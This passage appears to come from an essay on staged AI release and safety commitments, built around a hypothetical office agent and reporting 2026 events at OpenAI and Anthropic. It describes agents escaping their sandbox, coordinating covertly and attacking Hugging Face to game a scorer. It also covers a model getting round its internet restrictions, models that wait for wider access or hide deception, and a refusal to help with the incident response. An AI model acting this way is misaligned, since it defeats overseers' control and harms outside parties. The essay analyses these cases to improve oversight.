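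The two sides therefore agree about much of the arithmetic. Strigini himself, writing with a critic of the simpler models in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), says that mass deployment requires confidence established before extensive driving. They still disagree about whether a developer's prior belief is trustworthy enough to justify exposing the public. Clean operation alone cannot settle that, because the guarantee assumes that belief. Koopman's objection is strongest when a company chooses the 90% figure itself and outsiders cannot examine its reasons.

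### Treating the system as a black box

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticizes the methods above for treating the car as a black box and counting all miles as equal, whatever the road or weather. A car can collect a long clean record by driving in easy conditions.

Popov's invented example has five driving conditions with different accident rates. Five cars drive 100 miles each without an accident. The assessor had expected 10% of their miles to be in the most dangerous condition, but about 25% were. Popov updates both the accident rate in each condition and the expected mix of conditions. He then compares the probability that the overall rate is below 2 accidents per 1,000 miles.

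| Method | Probability that the rate is below 2 per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|
| Before the 500 miles | 41% |
| Black box with a complete prior | 56% |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 54% |
| Separate rates for each condition | 36% |

After the failure-free miles, the assessor estimated a somewhat lower risk in every driving condition but expected more driving in the most dangerous one, so the overall estimated risk rose. Conservative Bayesian inference did not account for this increase because it uses a cautious prior but still treats all miles alike.

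The example shows that a clean record can justify a worse forecast, but not how often this happens. Popov chose its numbers to illustrate the point, and assumed that a clean mile in one condition gives no information about the others. A black-box model is based on the opposite assumption, that a clean mile in any condition counts fully for all of them. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The result also depends on using the test mileage to predict later driving. If a developer chooses the test routes itself, their mix is weak evidence of where customers will drive.

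A developer can still follow his main advice and keep separate records for each kind of use. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a model for safety-related machine learning with a separate failure probability for each situation. Suppose only 2,000 of the office agent's 100,000 clean tasks involved shared mailboxes. By the rule of three, the upper bound for those tasks is 150 serious incidents per 100,000, which is 50 times the overall bound. If the second stage includes 50,000 shared-mailbox tasks, the clean record raises the guaranteed chance of no incident among them only from 90% to 91%.

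### A rule for widening, holding or narrowing

Some regulators have considered tying expansion to measured results. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* outlines five stages for robotaxis, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service. Each stage sets limits on factors such as fleet size, area, hours and weather. To advance, an operator must meet standards for collisions, unplanned stops, obstruction of emergency crews and other indicators. The authority illustrated the framework with a simulated operator.

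The office agent's company needs a rule that also accounts for what users lose by waiting. It can adopt the following rule before the first stage.

1. If an indicator has reached its trigger level, or the company has withdrawn its forecast, staff carry out the agreed response and do not widen the release. No expected benefit overrides this.
2. For common errors, staff check the limit already set, at most a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 4 per 100,000 tasks. After one error in the first stage, this chance is 1.4%.
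3. For each serious failure mode and each main type of task, staff calculate the guaranteed chance of a clean next stage. The company sets a minimum of 92%. Where the result is lower, as for the shared mailboxes, it admits fewer tasks of that type or gathers more evidence about them.
4. Among the options that remain, the company chooses the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting expected harm.

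Suppose the shared mailboxes stay out of the second stage, and the remaining 500,000 tasks are worth $1 each to users. The least favourable calculation gives a 6% chance of a serious incident. Holding the release, like lowering its volume, is worthwhile only if the company uses the extra time to look for flaws. It could spend ten days attacking the blocking program in a test environment, which would have a 50% chance of finding a flaw if there is one. The delay would cost users $150,000 in benefits, and the testing would halve the risk to 3%. The company could also narrow the release to the draft-only version, which is worth $0.20 per task. The table gives the expected net benefit of each option for three levels of harm, including harm from any repeat incidents before the company can stop the agent.

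| Harm if the failure occurs | Widen now | Hold for tests, then widen | Narrow to draft-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | **$380,000** | $290,000 | $100,000 |
| $6 million | $140,000 | **$170,000** | $100,000 |
| $20 million | −$700,000 | −$250,000 | **$100,000** |

Widening the release is the best choice if the harm is below $5 million, holding is best between $5 million and about $8 million, and narrowing is best above that. The company rarely knows the harm this precisely, but it can usually tell which range is most plausible. If its estimates span two ranges, it should take the more cautious option, because it can widen the release later but cannot recall a leaked file.

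A total like this can hide who bears the harm. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that a reduction in net harm is only the starting point, in response to some supporters of self-driving cars who see a moral imperative to deploy them because they could save lives. An employee whose payroll file reaches a stranger may never have used the office agent, and gains nothing from the time it saves other people. The company therefore applies the minimum in the third step however large the benefits in the fourth appear.

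## Handling failures that no predicted range can bound

The company's rule for widening the release covers failures that the company has anticipated and can either count or block with a known barrier. Other failures give no warning, have not been anticipated by anyone, or do so much harm that even one is unacceptable. Engineers do not rely on the observational method for such failures.

### What engineers exclude from the method

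Peck warned in 1969 that progressive failure, in which one part gives way and overloads the next, could make the method seriously uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues would use the method only where neither the ground nor the structure is prone to sudden or progressive collapse. A brittle part can carry its load without bending noticeably and then break. Instruments would give no warning, so engineers have to find the danger by analysing the design.

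O'Brien and colleagues describe three London projects where engineers could not use the observational method safely. In tunnels for Heathrow's Terminal 5, the unbolted concrete lining could collapse suddenly if it lost compression, and the critical stress was hard to measure. The engineers removed that danger with local works and used the method for most of the basement. At Limehouse Basin, a trial indicated that a temporary wall might fail within seven days, too soon for any contingency measure. At a Heathrow car park, ground movements of only 5 to 10 millimetres quickly cracked the concrete columns. Nobody had expected this, and two apparently similar car parks nearby had survived larger movements undamaged.

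An AI developer can copy the Terminal 5 solution by handling the sudden failure separately and staging the rest of the release. The car park is a harder case because engineers can exclude only the dangers they recognise.

### Four ways in which updating can fail

Bayesian updating depends on assumptions that are reasonable for frequent small errors, such as the office agent's unwanted replies. Each kind of failure in the table breaks a different assumption.

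| Kind of failure | Assumption it breaks | What the developer can still estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A type that nobody listed | The prior covers every possibility | How often new types appear |
| Harm with a heavy tail | Past losses indicate the size of future ones | The chance of a new worst loss, but not its size |
| Behaviour that changes with scale, or waits | Earlier and later tasks come from the same process | How fast the risk would grow under an assumed mechanism |
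| A single irreversible event | The developer can learn from a failure and correct the forecast | How low the risk must be, and how much evidence that would take |

### Failure types that nobody listed

A possibility the company never considered has, in effect, a prior probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. If nobody imagined that the office agent might accept a contract on a user's behalf, no indicator will count such acceptances.

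A longer list helps, but it may never be complete. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* explains that fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, worked well for mechanical and electrical systems whose parts engineers could list in full. The refinery at Kawasaki was a more open system, because it also depended on soil deposits and earthquakes. Its engineers used event trees, which work forward from a starting event to its consequences. The office agent is open in the same way, since anyone can send it a message. The company can work out the possible consequences of only the kinds of message it thinks of.

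*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes hazard analysis, the search for circumstances that could lead to harm, as one of the most difficult and failure-prone steps in building critical systems. It attributes modern aircraft accidents to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and reports that none resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements.

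The company can still estimate how often new types of failure will appear. Suppose its reviewers record every failure that no indicator covers. After 600,000 tasks, they have found seven types, five of which occurred once and two twice. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses only the types seen once:

chance that the next task shows a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ tasks observed

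This gives 5 ÷ 600,000, or about 0.8 per 100,000 tasks. The rule works by treating a task picked at random from the 600,000 as if it were the latest. That task would have shown a new type of failure only if its failure occurred nowhere else in the record, which is true of five tasks. The next task should have about the same chance of showing a new type, provided that the agent's use has not changed. At this rate, there is a 57% chance that the next 100,000 tasks will include at least one new type, so the company should prepare for surprises as a normal part of the release.

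The estimate doesn't measure severity. It counts a meeting booked in the wrong time zone and a deleted archive as one type each, so a disastrous type could follow five harmless ones. It also depends on how finely reviewers divide failures into types, and it leaves out any failure they don't notice.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the next stage is much larger than the record. As the agent reveals more types, fewer remain to be found, so the company cannot simply multiply the rate by the number of tasks. A standard extension, the Good–Toulmin formula, corrects for this:

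expected new types = N₁t − N₂t² + N₃t³ − …

Here N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the numbers of types seen once, twice and three times, and t is the size of the next stage divided by the size of the record. For another 600,000 tasks, t is 1 and the formula predicts three new types, which is reasonable. For the third stage of 5 million tasks, t is 8.3 and the formula predicts minus 97. If one of the types seen twice had occurred a third time, the prediction would be plus 551. The prediction varies this much because the formula multiplies the counts by powers of t, which magnifies the effect of chance events in the record. The company can avoid this by pausing to repeat the estimate each time the record has doubled.

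### Losses with a heavy tail

The company forecasts how often the agent errs. To forecast total harm, it also needs to know how bad the errors are, and a few extreme cases may account for most of the harm.

If the agent's error rate stays near 1 per 100,000 tasks, it will have made about 55 out-of-scope actions by the end of the third stage and will make about 500 more in the fourth. If all 555 come from the same distribution of harm, whatever its shape, each is equally likely to be the worst, so there is a 90% chance (500 ÷ 555) that the worst will occur in the fourth stage.

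How much larger the worst loss in the fourth stage will be depends on how losses are distributed. Suppose that every error costs at least $100 and that larger losses are rarer in proportion to their size, so one in ten exceeds $1,000 and one in a hundred exceeds $10,000. The worst of the first 55 losses will typically be about $8,000. The worst of the next 500, in the fourth stage, will typically be about $72,000, with a one in ten chance of exceeding $475,000. If losses instead followed an exponential distribution, in which large losses become rare much faster, the worst loss in the fourth stage would typically be only about 1.5 times the worst of the first 55.

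The company can barely tell from its first 55 losses which case it is in. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, only five or six of them would exceed $1,000, and the company would have to infer the chance of a million-dollar loss from those few. The average loss would not stabilize either, because an occasional huge loss would keep raising it.

Shared causes can produce such tails. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* notes that neighbouring tanks at Kawasaki stood on similar soil, so several were more likely to fail in the same earthquake. Copies of the office agent have more in common than the tanks did. They all run the same model, so one faulty update could cause errors in every office on the same morning.

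### Behaviour that changes with scale, or waits

The updating formula treats 10,000 tasks as the same evidence whether one agent performs them or a thousand do. This is wrong if a failure requires agents to interact. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 1,000 agents form 499,500. Suppose any pair has a one-in-a-million chance each day of starting a harmful exchange. Ten agents running for 1,000 days would have about a 4% chance of producing one. A thousand agents running for ten days would have a chance of over 99%, although the number of agent-days is the same. A developer should therefore limit how many agents run at once and whether they can reach each other, as well as the number of tasks.

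A failure can also depend on a condition that has not yet occurred. Suppose the company estimates a 1% chance that its agent will behave well until it gets permission to pay invoices and then misuse it. A clean record of 600,000 tasks without that permission is equally likely whether or not the fault exists, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 1%. A clean record is just as uninformative about an attacker who is waiting for wider access. Only a test that creates the condition can change the estimate, and the test may miss the problem if the model or the attacker can tell that it is a test.

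In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones, such as a valve that has stuck open but isn't needed until an emergency. The engineer worries that training an AI system to pass tests for deception may also teach it to deceive without detection, turning an evident failure into a hidden one. A drop in detected deception could then mean that the system has learned to hide it.

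### A failure that can happen only once

Updating predictions after a failure helps only with later decisions. If the first failure cannot be undone, as when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the update comes too late, and the records the developer had beforehand contained no failures to learn from.

The developer can still calculate how much evidence an acceptable risk would require. The engineer writing for MIRI recounts that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, decided to leave if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above three in a million. To show by the rule of three that the risk in a coming stage is below that limit, a developer would need to have run a million times as many tasks as the stage contains without a failure. For the office agent's fourth stage, this would be 50 trillion tasks. No staged release can supply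 that much evidence, so the case for safety has to come from the system's design. Compton's colleagues could calculate the risk because they understood the physics, but developers have no comparable theory of large AI models.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 combined several of these problems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

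METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. These counts are approximate because METR worked at OpenAI for six days and relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read the records.

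Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

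A list of failure modes drawn up beforehand would probably have included parts of this incident. OpenAI had designed its controls to prevent unauthorised internet access, and researchers have known for years that models cheat on tests. METR's recent *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The list would probably not have included hundreds of agents with separate tasks forming a group, dividing the work and adopting each other's goals. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

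The separate parts were visible well before the intrusion began on 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response | Days before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes none | 46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents using a message board during a test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 |
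| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI rebuilds the service, closes the known flaws and resumes testing on 7 July | 6 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | None until another alert on 19 July | 3 |

By late May, the agents had already committed two forbidden acts, reaching the internet and communicating with other agents. If OpenAI had agreed to halt the work after a single case of either, it could have stopped more than six weeks before the attack without foreseeing the whole chain of events. But the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They repaired the flaws the agents had used, and within days the agents found others.

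A trigger level of one might also have caused too many alarms. When OpenAI later examined a training run for the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. An indicator that counted every case equally would have stayed within its predicted range. Counting the more serious cases separately would have shown the increase.

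OpenAI says that its present monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next unfamiliar failure, because OpenAI developed it further after learning what had happened. The incident also doesn't show how often such failures would occur when customers use the models. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product reduced the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the level in the test setting. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release.

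### Measures that do not depend on a forecast

A developer can set limits that stay in place however good the results are. From the first stage through the fourth, the office agent's company might bar the agent from paying invoices and cap its messages to outside recipients at 20 an hour per office. The message cap also removes part of the heavy tail by limiting how much harm one fault can do before someone notices. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, and the agent must not be able to change that software.

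The company can choose them by designing for the worst case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the nuclear industry's "design basis", the worst conditions that a plant must withstand. The company could assume that the agent will try to send every file it can read to a stranger, without needing to know why this would happen or how likely it is. The company would then probably keep payroll files where the agent cannot read them, instead of relying only on the program that blocks such messages. This protects against any cause of a payroll leak through the agent, including causes nobody has thought of, but not against events worse than the assumed case.

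Several barriers are safer than one if they fail independently. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail together once in a million. But if one in ten of those failures has a cause that disables both, such as a stolen password, they will fail together about once in 10,000. At Kawasaki, firewalls separated the groups of tanks, but underground drains connected many of them. OpenAI's agents likewise ran in separate environments but could all reach the same internal service. When agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the intrusion-detection tool. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks.

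Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI safety plans that rely on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. They prefer a separate guard that is simple enough to check thoroughly. Each new safeguard needs its own hazard analysis, since it can fail in new ways. For example, a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay brings hazards of its own.

The response table already lets any reviewer suspend the agent after a dangerous failure that no other row covers. The company still has to decide which unfamiliar events should trigger a suspension, because the Good–Turing estimate suggests that they could be frequent. At 250,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.8 per 100,000 would mean about two new types of failure a day, at least at first. If the company stopped the release for each one, the release could not proceed. It could instead suspend the agent only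 for crossing certain boundaries, whatever the cause, such as contacting a system outside the customer's office, changing its own permissions or logs, or exchanging instructions with another customer's agent. Other new failures would go to reviewers.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for its most severe alerts. The on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have changed the decision of 27 June, when staff had found the source of the activity but had not shown that it was harmless. The outcome would have depended largely on whether they considered the activity explained once they had found its source.

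If none of these measures makes the worst case tolerable, the remaining option is to withhold the system or release it without the capability that creates the danger. O'Brien and colleagues take this position on their own method, saying that engineers should not start if they cannot change the design in time.

### How far to take precaution

The argument for precaution is that a developer that holds back a safe system loses some benefits but can release it later, while a developer whose released system causes an irreversible disaster cannot correct its decision. So when the possible harm is severe enough, the developer should have to show that the system is safe, and doubt should count against release.

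An engineer writing for MIRI says that mature industries do not begin operations whose safety they cannot guarantee to the required confidence. By the engineer's rough estimate, well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of one death from a single source, and demand far more protection where an accident could poison a city. The engineer contrasts this with a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The engineer thinks even a far lower figure would justify halting the development of superintelligent AI, but concedes that the comparison is loose, because the survey covers a whole field rather than one project's yearly risk, and because it leaves out the benefits.

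Critics object that the principle can forbid everything. Suppose the office agent's next stage is worth $500,000 to users, and someone imagines a failure that would cost $10 trillion. The company would have to show that the failure's probability is below one in 20 million, and no test could show that. An ordinary mail program would fail the same standard. Withholding a system can also do harm, as Hugging Face found when Anthropic's models refused to help it respond to the July attack. A rule that forbids any action with a conceivable catastrophic outcome could therefore forbid both releasing a system and withholding it.

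Safety engineers partly avoid this problem by considering only credible scenarios. For the MIRI engineer, an exploding reactor is credible and a meteor striking the plant is not. But an unlisted failure has no known mechanism that would make it credible beforehand, as with the car park at Heathrow. A developer that considers only failures with a known mechanism will miss these, but it could never release anything if it also had to rule out failures without one.

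The company can base its precautions on what the agent is able to do instead of on every story about how it might go wrong. Without access to payroll files or payments, the office agent could at worst misuse the mail, documents and calendars it can reach. The company can decide whether that is tolerable without estimating how likely it is. The harm stays within that limit only if the barriers hold, so the company has to retest them whenever the agent gets better at finding flaws. If a model could give any user a working attack on a power grid, the worst case after its safeguards fail is intolerable. For that capability, the precautionary argument is much stronger than the objection, and the developer should withhold it.

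## Making the commitments hold under pressure

The invented company has set its trigger levels, response actions and permanent limits, but its managers can still override them. Suppose the office agent reaches its stop level in the fourth stage, when it handles 250,000 tasks a day and the company earns $0.10 on each. A 20-day stop would cost $500,000 in revenue, and a rival is offering customers a similar agent. The managers could order staff to switch the company's agent back on.

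### Why a company might ignore its own trigger

The managers can calculate the lost revenue to the day, but the harm from continuing is uncertain, comes later, and falls partly on people who are not customers. The managers may also blame a high count on a faulty grader, and staff may need days to rule that out.

The pressure grows when a rival does not stop. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), argues that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, others face pressure to match it. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that a pause it made in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing what standards its rivals applied.

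The managers may not have to break the rule, because they can rewrite it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

Pausing can also benefit a developer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a pause in releases on 30 November. A day's share price does not measure lost sales, however. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused in August. He expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

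### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky described a general form for such promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays development or release if they are not ready. Most large developers have since published safety frameworks built around such promises. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey of twelve such policies, in which nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

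A company needs both capability thresholds and the trigger levels used in a staged release. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, usually when asked to in a test, while a trigger level describes what the system does in use. An office agent could become much better at finding security flaws without taking any out-of-scope action, and a careless update could double its errors without adding any ability. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards before going further, whereas reaching a trigger level means narrowing or stopping a release already under way.

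A capability threshold also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the level 25 days later. OpenAI began to act before this confirmation, but a developer under more pressure could have waited.

The wording of the "then" part matters as much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, regardless of release plans. A 2025 post on LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

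### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

The table separates what a published rule required from what the company chose to do at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Published rule | Required or chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause training | Its own earlier policy contained the pledge | Chosen |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of stricter security controls | Safeguards during development for a Critical model | Required, though OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the level |
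| By 18 August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and holds back its largest run | The same rule, as far as the work involved Astra | Partly required |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI halts training and other tool-using work on its most capable models | A rule for pausing flagged activity | Chosen, beyond the flagged run |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cites its safety standards | Apparently chosen |
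| 30 November | Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models | Its chief executive calls its measures voluntary | Chosen |

Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew this promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The argument is serious, but it applies whenever a rival is less careful, which is also when keeping a promise to pause would put a developer at the greatest disadvantage. Anterola and colleagues add that version 3.0 dropped cyberattacks as a category. The previous version had named the danger without setting a threshold.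 Anthropic still tests for it, but the policy does not commit the company to add safeguards in response to any result.

OpenAI's August pauses had a clearer basis in its rules. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. Fortune says OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety. But the two-week pause covered all of its latest models intended for release, and OpenAI also cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for slowing down. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new controls came at great cost and delayed its research. It estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

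OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after saying that it wanted more evidence of alignment first. It had not said what evidence would be enough, though it had tests it could have used to set a condition for restarting. One was based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of its attempts at these tasks, and that Astra never did. A developer could name such a test and the passing result before it pauses, so that outsiders can check the decision to resume.

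The September pause began with a failure to carry out a response. On 20 September, a research model in training got round its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. This led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts. If that rule applied here, the response took about five times as long as allowed.

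That rule covered only the flagged activity, but OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

In the same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The office agent failed in the same way, and a capability threshold would not catch this kind of failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

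Anthropic also changed its position on pausing. In mid-August it said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, so the pause applies to releases, not research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on the pace of development.

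Both companies stopped work or releases without a published rule that clearly required it, and one of them had dropped a rule that might have. They stopped after the Hugging Face attack, while politicians and the press were watching them closely, so their behaviour in those months is weak evidence of what they would do in a year with no such attack and less scrutiny.

### How specific the frameworks are

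In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

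| Area | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including monitoring against thresholds | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" and didn't make clear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Companies also tended to promise future safeguards rather than specify them in advance, and under Peck's standard a response counts only if it has been prepared.

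Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They recorded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring required subjective judgment. Their benchmark came from an earlier proposal that one of the assessors co-wrote, so a company with a different but sound approach could score poorly. The assessment predates Anthropic's version 3.0.

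### What a measurable threshold looks like

Anterola and colleagues try to replace such wording with numbers that outsiders could audit. At present, the same model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks, which describes what a model can do, without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, which describes the additional harm expected. The paper proposes a common minimum and a shared way to measure it, which would leave companies free to set stricter limits. For each type of attack, it estimates:

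expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The developer calculates this with and without AI and takes the difference. It then multiplies the difference by a factor that depends on the form of release, which is 1 for a public programming interface, less for restricted access, and possibly more for published weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time, and cause $1 million of harm with each success. The annual harm is $20 million. If a model raised attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the annual harm would rise by $25 million to $45 million. If releasing the model only to vetted users multiplied that increase by 0.2, the added harm would be $5 million. Under a limit of $10 million of added harm, the developer could release the model to vetted users but not to the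 public.

But if the true factor for vetted users were 0.5, the restricted release would add $12.5 million and exceed the limit. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weakest on this factor, and they present their values as illustrations. The current level of harm is also uncertain. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too weak to support any estimate.

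For AI systems that automate AI research, the paper uses a different trigger, which is closer to a predicted range. The developer measures the past rate of AI progress and checks whether a new model breaks the trend. This trigger does not require anyone to estimate harm, but a break in the trend shows only that progress has sped up, not how dangerous the new model is.

### Ways of binding a developer

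Publishing a trigger level makes it embarrassing to ignore, provided outsiders can find out when the system has reached it. Publication also lets outsiders see later changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that without a record of changes outsiders could not easily tell a reasonable revision from a retreat. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows a better practice, at least for goals, by preserving the original wording and target date of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully changed.

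Automatic action takes the decision away from people who are under pressure. For example, the software that runs a research model at OpenAI must get permission from a central service, Control Room, before the model produces output. Once a person or a monitoring model orders a job to stop, the service refuses further requests. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports a maximum delay of 35 seconds, and says that output also stops if the service itself fails.

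At its fourth-stage pace, the office agent would handle about 100 tasks in 35 seconds and about 26,000 in the two and a half hours that OpenAI needed in September. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a program triggers the stop. Managers can also change the software, so automating the response protects a commitment against hesitation better than against a deliberate decision to abandon it.

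Outside evaluators make it harder to hide such a decision. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Amodei writes that the company has since begun working with them. These evaluators could read the incident logs themselves instead of relying on the company's summary. METR had six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack, whereas a permanent evaluator could watch a whole release. But access alone does not let evaluators stop anything, and those who depend on the company for access or payment may hesitate to object.

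A contract can attach a price to breaking the commitment. The office agent's company could promise its customers that it will switch to the draft-only version at the stop level, and pay a penalty if it does not. If ignoring the trigger would earn the company $500,000, the penalty deters it only if:

chance of discovery × penalty > $500,000

With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million. If an outside evaluator raised the chance to 90%, about $560,000 would be enough. Evaluators and penalties therefore work better together than alone. But a contract protects only those who sign it. The customers may prefer to waive the penalty and keep the agent running, and an employee whose payroll file the agent leaks has no say in that decision.

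### What the law requires

The law can protect people who are not party to the contract. The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish frameworks.

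| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Required response | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
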